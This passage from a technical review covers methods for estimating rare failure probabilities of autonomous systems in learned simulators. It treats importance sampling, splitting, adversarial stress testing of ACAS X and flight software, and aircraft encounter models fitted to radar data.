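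Three tests compared this method with plain Monte Carlo and a cross-entropy method that ignores the state. In the crosswalk test, a car with noisy perception approaches a pedestrian. In the collision avoidance test, an intruding aircraft varies its vertical speed. The last test uses an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, with errors in its measurements of orientation and rotation. The table gives the average error over ten trials, plus or minus the spread.

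| System | Random numbers per rollout | Failures per 100,000 | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 6.6 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The ten million plain rollouts used to compute the reference values contain only about 200 to 660 failures, so those values have errors of roughly 4% to 7%. The small biases in the last column may therefore not be real.

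The fitted rule also shows how the system fails. For the F-16, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The cross-entropy proposal's average disturbance was close to zero at that point, so it must have reached its failures by sampling very widely, which made the weights very unequal.

A state-dependent proposal needs a simulator whose state can be read at every step. It can still miss failures when two opposite disturbances in the same state both lead to failure, because a single normal distribution then has the same problem as in the gust example.

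In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) use *normalizing flows*, neural networks that transform a complicated distribution into a standard normal one and can be run backwards. They trained flows on simulated outcomes for a wheeled robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16, then ran the cross-entropy method in the transformed space, where the distribution has a simpler shape. The estimated failure probabilities for the three systems were 92%, 96% and almost 100% too low without the transformation, and 46% too high, 4% too low and 61% too low with it.

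The F-16 estimates were very wrong, even though they varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across 20 runs. These failures were also not rare, at 4 to 7 in 1,000. The F-16 flow was trained on a million simulations, and counting the failures in a set of that size would estimate the probability to within about 2%. The method makes more sense when an engineer already has a trained flow and wants to try many definitions of failure.

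### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does without weights. It breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. For a series of falling thresholds γ1 > γ2 > … > γM = γ on the safety score,

p = P(f ≤ γ1) × P(f ≤ γ2 | f ≤ γ1) × … × P(f ≤ γM | f ≤ γM−1).

The adaptive version chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Run N rollouts from the base distribution and sort them by safety score.
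2. Discard the K safest rollouts and set the threshold so that only the others lie below it.
3. Replace each discarded rollout with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Copy it up to the moment when its score first fell below the threshold, then simulate the rest again with fresh random draws.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches γ.

The estimated failure probability is ((N − K)/N) raised to the number of stages, times the fraction of the final rollouts that fail. If each stage discards a tenth of the rollouts, reaching a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 109 stages. If the copies were independent, a 10% error would require N of about 1,200 and about 14,500 rollouts in total, most of them partial. That is about four times as many as the cross-entropy method needs in the gust example, but 700 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs. In practice, copies share their early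 history, which increases the error.

Splitting suits some learned simulators for which importance sampling is impossible. The engineer only has to save a rollout, restart it from the middle and draw new random numbers, without needing to know their probability densities. But step 3 never redraws anything fixed at the start, such as the initial positions or a random choice of driver model. To vary those, she needs another technique, such as changing the starting values in small random steps.

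Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied splitting to a simulated car that has to change lanes on a motorway. The learned part of their simulator is the car's perception. They fitted a statistical model to 65,500 entries of real lidar data to reproduce how often the detector misses an object and how far it misplaces the objects it detects.

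They wrote four traffic rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Each formula also yields a number that measures how far a rollout is from breaking the rule, which they used as the safety score. Their software updates the score at each time step without recomputing it from the beginning, so finding the point at which to copy a survivor takes little computation. They started with 250 rollouts, discarded 25 per stage, and took reference values from 100,000 plain rollouts.

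| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Preserve traffic flow | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Importance sampling can fail badly over many time steps, as the cross-entropy column shows. For the traffic flow rule, the proposal produced more and more failures as fitting went on, while the estimated failure probability kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the proposal had learned to produce a small set of very unlikely failures instead of the common ones.

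Splitting did much better, but its advantage over plain Monte Carlo is less clear. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran only 250 rollouts of plain Monte Carlo. For the traffic flow rule, splitting would need roughly 1,300 partial rollouts on top of its first 250. With the same number of full rollouts, plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures and had an error of about 40%, whereas the splitting estimates had a spread almost as large as the true probability. For the rarest rule, where splitting should help most, the estimate was seven times the reference, though that reference is based on only about five failures. For this rule, discarding too few or too many rollouts per stage also often left a stage in which every rollout had the same score, so the algorithm could not continue.

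Splitting can miss failure modes too. If the rollouts leading to one mode look safe at first, the algorithm discards them early, and all later copies descend from rollouts heading for another mode. In a two-variable test by Arief and colleagues, splitting's estimates were 30% to 40% too low. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) proposes handling such problems by combining adaptive importance sampling with a sequence of nested events like those in splitting.

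### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds of splitting with a gradual penalty on safety. At stage k, they sample scenarios from a distribution proportional to

ρk(x) = p0(x) exp(−βk max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

When βk is 0, this is the base distribution. As βk grows, safe scenarios become less likely, and in the limit only failures remain. In the one-sided gust example, the penalty gives the distribution below 4.265 the shape of a normal centred at βk, so raising βk from 0 to 4 moves the samples steadily towards failure.

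If Zk is the total of ρk over all scenarios, then p is the product of the ratios Zk/Zk−1, times the fraction of the last stage's samples that fail. *Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio using samples from both neighbouring stages:

Zk/Zk−1 = E_k−1[√(ρk/ρk−1)] / E_k[√(ρk−1/ρk)],

where E_k is the average under stage k. The estimate is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. To increase the overlap, they train a normalizing flow at each stage that maps its samples to something close to a standard normal distribution. This is the "neural" part of the name.

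The method moves samples from one stage to the next with a Markov chain that uses the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change a scenario to make it more dangerous. If the simulator is built from neural networks, backpropagation can often compute this gradient, provided that the policy and the safety score are also differentiable. If the chain mixes well and N is large, the computing effort grows with the square of log p. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ then takes about four times the effort of estimating one of 10⁻⁵, whereas plain Monte Carlo would take 100,000 times the effort.

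They tested the method on six problems and gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, computed as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Problem | Failures per 100,000 | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable formula | 0.36 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
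| Mountain car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy A | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The mountain car is a small control task of getting a car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that its controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range when the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random initial speed, which the proof does not cover, and the controller failed 1.6 times in 100,000. The failure region has a very irregular shape, which may be why splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo.

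A sampler that follows the gradient can work even with a hundred variables, as in the rocket tests, where 100 random numbers describe the wind during a landing. The racing tests have only 24 variables, which determine the shape of the track, but the errors are much larger. The racing game provides no gradients, so the researchers had to use those of a fitted approximation. The two racing policies have almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but policy A fails catastrophically about two and a half times as often. It also has two distinct failure modes, while policy B has one.

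### A certified upper bound

All these methods can still underestimate p without warning. Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on p, which is less precise but comes with a guarantee. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier version of their method for normally distributed scenarios.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every variable also causes one. So if the policy survives a scenario, it also survives every scenario that is no more extreme in any variable. These safe scenarios form a box stretching from the origin to the scenario tested. The method treats everything outside the boxes found this way as a failure, which overestimates the failure region but includes all of it.

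In the one-sided gust example, suppose the strongest gust the policy is known to survive is 4.0. The method counts every gust above 4.0 as a failure and gives a bound of 3.2 in 100,000. If another rollout shows that the policy survives 4.2, the bound falls to 1.3 in 100,000, close to the true value of 1 in 100,000.

With many variables, the union of boxes has a jagged edge and too many dominating points. So the researchers train a neural network to separate safe from failing scenarios, then adjust its cutoff until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. The network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so an optimisation program can find all of its dominating points. The researchers then sample from a mixture centred on these points to estimate the probability of the enlarged failure region. In a test where one car follows another, using the network reduced the number of dominating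 points from 5,644 to 42.

The certified method did well in tests where the true probability was known. In the two-variable test, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, though its reported error was usually below 5%. The certified method started from the same poor samples and still produced a valid upper bound. In a random-walk test, its bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

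Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a driving or flying policy. A controller might ignore a weak gust and fail, but respond to a stronger one and recover. Two disturbances might also cancel out. For the car-following test, Arief and colleagues plotted pairs of variables and saw a monotone pattern, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. If the assumption is false, the bound can be too low. The method also requires a known base distribution with thin tails, and the scenario must include everything random in the rollout. If a world model adds hidden noise, the same scenario can succeed once and fail the next time, so a single success can't certify that any scenario is safe.

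Even when every assumption holds, the certificate bounds the simulated probability p_M, not the real one, p_R. The simulator determines which scenarios count as safe, and the fitted base distribution determines how likely each scenario is. If p_R is three times p_M, an upper bound of 2.5 times p_M is correct for the simulator but too low for the real system.

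## How does adversarial search find failures, and can it say how likely they are?

To find an example of a failure before estimating its probability, an engineer can treat testing as optimisation and search for the scenario x with the lowest safety score f(x).

### Falsification as optimisation

The least demanding searches treat the policy and simulator as a black box that takes in a scenario and returns a score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of S-TaLiRo, which uses general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a scenario and keeps those that lower the score, along with some that raise it, so that it can escape local minima. Other methods grow a tree of simulated states towards randomly chosen targets. They need access to the simulator's state and a measure of distance between states,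 which is hard to define when a state mixes variables of different types and scales.

If the policy, the simulator and the score are all differentiable, the engineer can use gradients. She repeats the step

x ← x − η∇f(x),

where η is a small step size. In the fifty-gust example from the previous section, the policy fails when the rescaled sum of the gusts exceeds 4.265. All fifty gusts have the same gradient, so a search that starts in calm air strengthens them together and reaches failure when each is about 0.60. A black-box search has to discover that direction by trial and error. But gradient steps can get stuck at a nearby low point that isn't a failure, and many simulators provide no gradients at all.

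*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to maximize its total reward. Here the agent is an adversary that chooses the disturbances one step at a time, so it can respond to what the policy does.

A search for any failure often returns a useless one. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no policy could avoid. They therefore search for the most likely failure.

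### Adaptive stress testing

Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, starts from a fixed initial state and looks for the disturbances that

maximise p0(x1 | s1) × … × p0(xT | sT), provided that the rollout ends in failure.

The adversary's state is the state of the whole simulation, including the policy's internal memory. Its action is the next disturbance, xt. It collects three kinds of reward:

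- ln p0(xt | st) for each disturbance;
- a bonus R_E, zero or more, if the rollout ends in failure;
- −d if the rollout ends without one, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the rollout came to failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and every failure gets the same bonus, however severe the crash. The most likely failing rollout therefore has the highest total reward.

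The engineer has to scale the miss distance so that a harmless gust doesn't get a higher reward than a failure. In the one-gust example, let d be 4.265 − x for a gust x that the policy survives, and set R_E to 0. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a gust is −x²/2, so the weakest gust that causes a failure gets a reward of −9.1. A harmless gust of 1 gets −3.3 − 0.5 = −3.8, so the adversary would prefer it to the failure. If the engineer multiplies d by 10, the harmless gust gets −33 and the best choice is a gust just above 4.265. A large bonus would also make failure the best outcome, but it gives the adversary no guidance until a rollout has failed.

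### Tree search and deep learning

The aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Their adversary therefore chooses a *seed* at each step, a number that sets the simulator's random number generator and determines the next disturbance. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator combined sensor, aircraft and pilot models, and was too complicated to control piece by piece. The simulator only has to output the probability of each disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. The same seeds reproduce the same rollout, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them from the start.

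Lee and colleagues choose the seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. Each rollout goes as follows:

1. Start at the root of the tree. At each point, pick the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/n). Q is the average total reward collected after choosing that seed, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to this point, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
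2. Add a new random seed to the options whenever their number is below kNᵃ. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and a = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it, and finish the rollout with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and keep a record of the best rollout so far.

A random seed produces a disturbance from the base distribution, so the search can only select among ordinary draws and is poor at finding failures that need one extreme disturbance. Among 25 gusts, the strongest is typically about 2, and the chance that any of them exceeds 4.265 is 1 in 4,000. The search is much better at finding failures in which many moderate disturbances add up. In the fifty-gust example, choosing the strongest of three draws at every step would give an average gust of 0.85 and a rescaled sum of about 6, well into the failure region.

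A neural network can replace the tree and output the disturbances directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposed this for a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a network with a memory, which can partly make up for a hidden state. Their adversary steers several ships towards one whose collision-avoidance system is under test. Earlier adversaries that set a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals could produce jerky, unrealistic courses, so this one sets waypoints instead, choosing a new one only when the ship nears the current one. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained adversary works across different encounters, whereas the tree search must start again for each one.

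### The ACAS X tests

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS, and gave Lee and colleagues prototypes to test. The learned part of their simulator is a statistical model fitted to radar data from across US airspace. It generates the pilots' intended manoeuvres and, in two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions. Simulated pilots obey a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary controls how they fly in the meantime. A failure is a near mid-air collision.

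In two further experiments, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one system fail while the other succeeded.

| Search | Encounters searched | Rollouts per encounter | Encounters with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
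| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions in the two-aircraft encounters at any computing budget tested, while the tree search found more collisions as its budget grew.

Most failures had several causes. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the one told to climb started from below the other. Some failures required manoeuvres that pilots hardly ever make, such as a sudden dive towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think that these are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

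The most useful failure the search found involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and an instruction to fly at the same climb rate, and they converged horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find failures that matter outside the simulator.

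The 18% success rate of the two-aircraft search does not measure how likely a failure is. Lee and colleagues quote a separate MIT Lincoln Laboratory study that simulated nearly six million encounters with a later prototype and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1.7 in 10,000, which is about a thousand times lower than the search's success rate.

Comparing two systems by their failure counts is also unreliable. The search returned the ten best rollouts for each encounter, which included 39 failures for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X, or 39% more for TCAS. In the Lincoln Laboratory simulations, TCAS failed 20%, 25% or 119% more often, depending on the set of encounters. The search counts correctly showed that ACAS X was safer but not by how much, partly because the 28 ACAS X failures came from only ten starting configurations.

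### The flight-management tests

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. The adversary chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the wind at each one. An expert set the distribution of the waypoints, and the distribution of the winds came from weather records. A failure was a turn whose length in the predicted path disagreed with the length implied by its radius and angle.

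The software needs a complete flight plan, so Moss and colleagues ran it only at the end of each rollout. They also changed the reward so that it was higher for larger errors, and multiplied the miss distance by 100 so that the log-likelihood would not dominate it. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing database of routes | 0 | – |
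| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. In a single comparison, the search reached its first failure about twice as fast as plain Monte Carlo. From about run 500, it mostly produced variations of failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of them differ only slightly. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Others, which only the search found, had waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one of these, two waypoints about 500 feet apart produced a turn that overshot its end by about three nautical miles.

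For estimating the failure probability p, the five failures from plain Monte Carlo are more useful than the 4,394 from the search. They give an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, with a relative error of roughly 45%. In the search, 88% of runs ended in failure, but this figure cannot be converted into a probability because the search chose each seed based on all the earlier results.

### What a failure, or the lack of one, says about p

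Even the most likely failure can give a misleading idea of p. Suppose a rollout has 20 steps and a sensor drops out at each step with probability 1%, independently of the other steps. Policy A fails if the sensor drops out at both step 10 and step 11. Policy B fails if the sensor drops out at any three or more steps.

| Policy | Probability of the likeliest failing rollout | Total failure probability |
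|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| B | 0.084 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |

Policy A's most likely failure is 99 times as probable as policy B's, but policy B fails ten times as often, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three steps out of 20. An engineer who ranked the policies by their most likely failure would wrongly pick policy B. The probability of a single failing rollout is only a lower bound on the failure probability p, though she can raise the bound by adding the probabilities of other failing rollouts.

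With continuous disturbances, the search doesn't even give a lower bound, because it returns a probability density instead of a probability. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing encounter and describe such values as unnormalised. The values are useful for comparing similar encounters but give little information about how often failures occur. In the fifty-gust example, the most likely failure has a density of about 10⁻²⁴, though the policy fails once in 100,000 rollouts.

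An adversarial search that finds no failure is even less informative. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no collision, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. Finding no failure with plain Monte Carlo is more informative. If p were 1 in 100,000 or more, the chance of seeing no failure in 300,000 plain rollouts would be at most 5%, so seeing none is evidence that p is lower.

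A search that finds no failures does not support such a conclusion. Suppose that a new controller survives every strong gust, but a resonance makes it fail for gusts between 2 and 2.0002. The failure probability is again about 1 in 100,000. If the safety score falls steadily as gusts get stronger, a search guided by that score will try stronger and stronger gusts and almost certainly miss the narrow band, however many rollouts it runs. Sitorus and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if a finite exploration finds no failure or if its estimated failure probability is acceptably low, but the first standard is much weaker than the second.

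### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) made an early attempt to use one model for both search and estimation. They trained a network to predict the probability, f̂(x), that a policy fails from starting condition x. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide training examples, so the network learned from existing records of earlier versions, which had failed often during training. It took the policy's stage of training as an extra input.

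Their two tasks used hand-written simulators. In the first, a car drives on a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid body has to stay standing from a random pose. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the base distribution, ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the policy failed. The table gives the number of rollouts, with medians over five policies for the first two rows.

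| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate of p within a factor of 3, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate of p within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows fell within a factor of 3 of the true value 95% of the time. The savings were about 200-fold and 3,100-fold for search but only 14-fold and 34-fold for estimation. Search needs to find only one failure, so it can concentrate on the most dangerous starting conditions, whereas an estimate has to account for all of them.

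With its training time included, the predictor found the first failure 27 times faster than plain Monte Carlo in driving and 61 times faster in the humanoid task. A simpler baseline, which reran the starting poses that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 rollouts to find a failure in the humanoid task. One of the five policies no longer failed from any of those poses, though it still failed in other cases.

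For estimation, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor to build a proposal distribution. They control the starting condition but not the randomness in the rest of the rollout, so the same start can end in success or failure. They prove that the best proposal is then

q(x) ∝ √f*(x) × p0(x),

where f*(x) is the true failure probability from x. A start that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore come up ten times as often, relative to the base distribution. If the start fully determined the outcome, f* would always be 0 or 1, its square root would be the same, and the formula would give the zero-variance proposal q*. The square-root version is the relevant one for a world model whose internal noise the engineer cannot control.

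Since the true f* is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor f̂ instead. Multiplying f̂ by a constant leaves q unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the predicted risks matter, and overstating every risk tenfold does no harm. They acknowledge that f̂ is misleading when the finished policy fails in ways that its weaker versions did not.

Suppose that one start in 1,000 is of type A and one in 1,000 is of type B. The policy fails once in 100 rollouts from either type and never from any other, so p is 2 in 100,000. The weaker versions failed only on type A. The predictor gives the correct failure rate of 1 in 100 for type A, but 1 in 100 million for all other starts, including those of type B. Half the draws from the resulting proposal are of type A, so 15,000 rollouts contain about 75 type A failures. Only seven or eight draws are of type B, and the chance that any of those fails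 is about 7%. The engineer will most likely report 1 in 100,000, half the true value, with an error of 12%.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator must have covered all the failures, because otherwise its variance would have been very large. But in this example, the variance looks small unless one of the rare type B failures turns up. They also checked their estimates directly against 5 million plain rollouts for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which is better evidence. They suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside their estimator and using the Monte Carlo estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of rollouts.

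Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. After 500,000 plain rollouts, 36 of the versions had never failed, so plain Monte Carlo could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen without it. A developer who deployed the final version by default would have missed the most reliable one.

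### Turning an adversary into a proposal

A trained adversary already makes failures frequent, so it is a natural proposal distribution. A deep-learning adversary can output a probability distribution over disturbances, π(x | s), in each state. After training ends, the engineer runs a fresh batch of rollouts with disturbances drawn from π and multiplies each failure by its importance weight, with π in place of q. The state-dependent proposals in the previous section work the same way but are trained differently.

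The usual reward for adaptive stress testing does not produce a good proposal, because the best adversary under that reward repeats the single likeliest failure. The Kullback-Leibler divergence shows what is missing. If every rollout under π ends in failure, then

D(π, q*) = ln p − E_π[ln p0(X) − ln π(X)].

Minimising this divergence means maximising the average of ln p0(X) − ln π(X). The first term is the log-likelihood reward. The second rewards variety, and its average is called *entropy*. An adversary that maximised the sum perfectly would be the zero-variance proposal. Some standard algorithms already include an entropy reward, such as soft actor-critic, which trained the adversary in an earlier version of the ship-testing method.

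With such an adversary, the formula also gives a lower bound on the failure probability p without importance weights. A divergence cannot be negative, so the average of ln p0(X) − ln π(X) is at most ln p.

However, this divergence puts π first, whereas the cross-entropy method puts q* first, and putting π first barely penalises a missed failure mode. If there are two equally probable modes and the adversary reproduces one of them perfectly, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69. Every rollout then has a weight of exactly p/2, so the engineer would see estimates with no spread, all half the true value.

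Mixing in a share α of the base distribution limits the importance weights, as it does for any proposal, but she should choose between the two distributions once per rollout. The weight of a whole rollout is then at most 1/α. If she chooses again at every step, that limit applies to each step separately, so with α = 0.1 the limit for a 50-step rollout is 10⁵⁰.

Tree search over seeds cannot serve directly as a proposal distribution because its choices have no simple probability density. The engineer can still fit a distribution around the failures the search finds and sample from that.

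### Covering several failure modes

The easiest way to find different failures is to run many searches from different starting points, as Lee and colleagues did before sorting the results by hand. A search can also give up some speed for variety. Uesato and colleagues picked the most dangerous starting point from a random batch instead of the most dangerous overall, partly to make the starting points more diverse. Finding the first failure took four to five times as many rollouts when the batches were a tenth of the size, and about half as many when they were ten times the size. The experiment counted only the first failure, so it could not show whether smaller batches found more kinds of failure.

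A more recent method maps a whole region of failures and then samples from it. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model that predicts which starting conditions fail and how uncertain each prediction is. The search mostly tests uncertain points near the predicted border between safety and failure, but picks some at random to avoid getting stuck in one place. They then draw a flat-sided shape around the predicted failures, sample evenly inside it, and mix these samples with ones from the base distribution. When failures are scattered, they suggest a separate shape for each cluster.

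Their method gives an upper bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. Because the proposal includes the base distribution, the bound holds even if the search missed a failure mode.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the shape missed some of the failures. Failures were not rare in this test, with a true probability of about 1.37%. With a million rollouts and β at one in a million, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, a small improvement on the 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo.

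The last term of the bound is a serious limitation for rare failures. W is never below 1, so at 95% confidence that term is at least 8.6/N. Even with the best possible proposal, getting the bound below 1 in 100,000 takes at least about 860,000 rollouts. Plain Monte Carlo can give a bound that low with 300,000 rollouts if none of them fails.

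## What did tests in simulators fitted to recorded air and road traffic find?

Aviation engineers began testing collision avoidance systems in learned simulators in the 1980s. These simulators, called *encounter models*, describe statistically how two aircraft behave when they come close to each other. The policy under test is a system such as TCAS or ACAS X.

### Encounter models fitted to radar tracks

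The research organisation MITRE developed the first encounter model in 1984 from radar data collected at 12 US sites (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The model helped justify the US requirement that larger transport aircraft carry TCAS, but it covered only vertical motion, so simulated aircraft could not turn. A later model, linked to the worldwide TCAS requirement, used 2,387 encounters from six radar sites and also left out turns.

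A sample of that size contains little information about rare behaviour. If pilots perform some manoeuvre in one encounter in 10,000, there is a 79% chance that 2,387 recorded encounters include no example of it.

The models built before ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field. They are *Bayesian networks*, which break the joint distribution of many variables into one small table per variable. Each table gives the probabilities of a variable's values for every combination of the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. Speed might have altitude as a parent, for example, since aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. The probability of a complete encounter is the product of the matching table entries:

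p0(x) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × …

Lincoln Laboratory (2008) chose which variables depend directly on which others by comparing how well different network structures explained the radar data. One network generates the starting state of both aircraft. A second network gives the next vertical rate and turn rate from the current values, and the simulator applies it repeatedly to produce the flight paths.

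When air traffic control is in contact with both aircraft, its instructions link their paths, so the model has to generate both paths together. For aircraft flying by sight without coordination, the simulator can generate each path separately and then combine them. Lincoln Laboratory built a model of the second kind, called an uncorrelated model, using data from more than 200 radars. Uncorrelated models are easier to fit because any recorded flight can serve as data, whether or not another aircraft was nearby.

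### Estimating collision risk

Regulators usually look at the *risk ratio*, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. Earlier simulation studies found that one such system, TCAS, cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. The risk ratio is less sensitive to some model errors than the probability of a near mid-air collision. If the encounter model makes close passes twice as common as they really are, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same.

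An encounter model also makes failures much less rare, because every rollout starts with two aircraft already near each other. If the nearly six million encounters in the ACAS X study quoted in the previous section were plain samples, they contained about 1,000 failures, for a relative error of about 3%. Plain Monte Carlo is then good enough, but it becomes impractical for much safer systems. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the example in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a relative error of 10% would take 100 billion encounters.

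Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) applied the cross-entropy method to this problem in *Improving Aircraft Collision Risk Estimation Using the Cross-Entropy Method*. A Bayesian network suits the method well, because refitting the proposal only requires weighted counting. The new table entry for a value v is

q(v | parents) = (total weight of failures with v and these parents) / (total weight of failures with these parents).

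How much this can save depends on the encounter model and the policy. Suppose two aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally in 2% of encounters, and the intruder changes its vertical speed at the last moment in 5% of those close passes. Suppose also that the system fails in 10% of the close passes with a late change, in 0.1% of the other close passes, and never when the aircraft pass further apart. The failure probability is then 11.9 in 100,000 encounters.

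| Proposal | Close passes | Late changes among close passes | Rollouts for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 2% | 5% | 840,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100% | 84% | 16,700 |
| Square-root rule | 100% | 34% | 5,800 |

The cross-entropy method reduces the number of rollouts needed here by a factor of 50, not counting the fitting. It isn't the best choice, though, because these two variables don't fully determine whether the system fails. The method samples in the proportions found among failures, 84% of which involve a late change. The other 16% of the failure probability is then estimated from only two or three failures in the whole batch, each with a hundred times the weight of the others. The square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues derived for such cases gives more rollouts to the steady intruders and reduces the number needed by a factor of about 144.

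With weighted counting, a value that never appears among the failures in a fitting round gets a new table entry of zero, and the proposal can never produce it again. A value that occurs in 1% of failures has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 failures. Blending each new table with the old one keeps the entry above zero.

### Where the aircraft estimates meet reality

The risk reduction of 62 assumes that both crews obey TCAS. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. A simulator in which every pilot complies cannot produce that failure, no matter how many encounters it runs.

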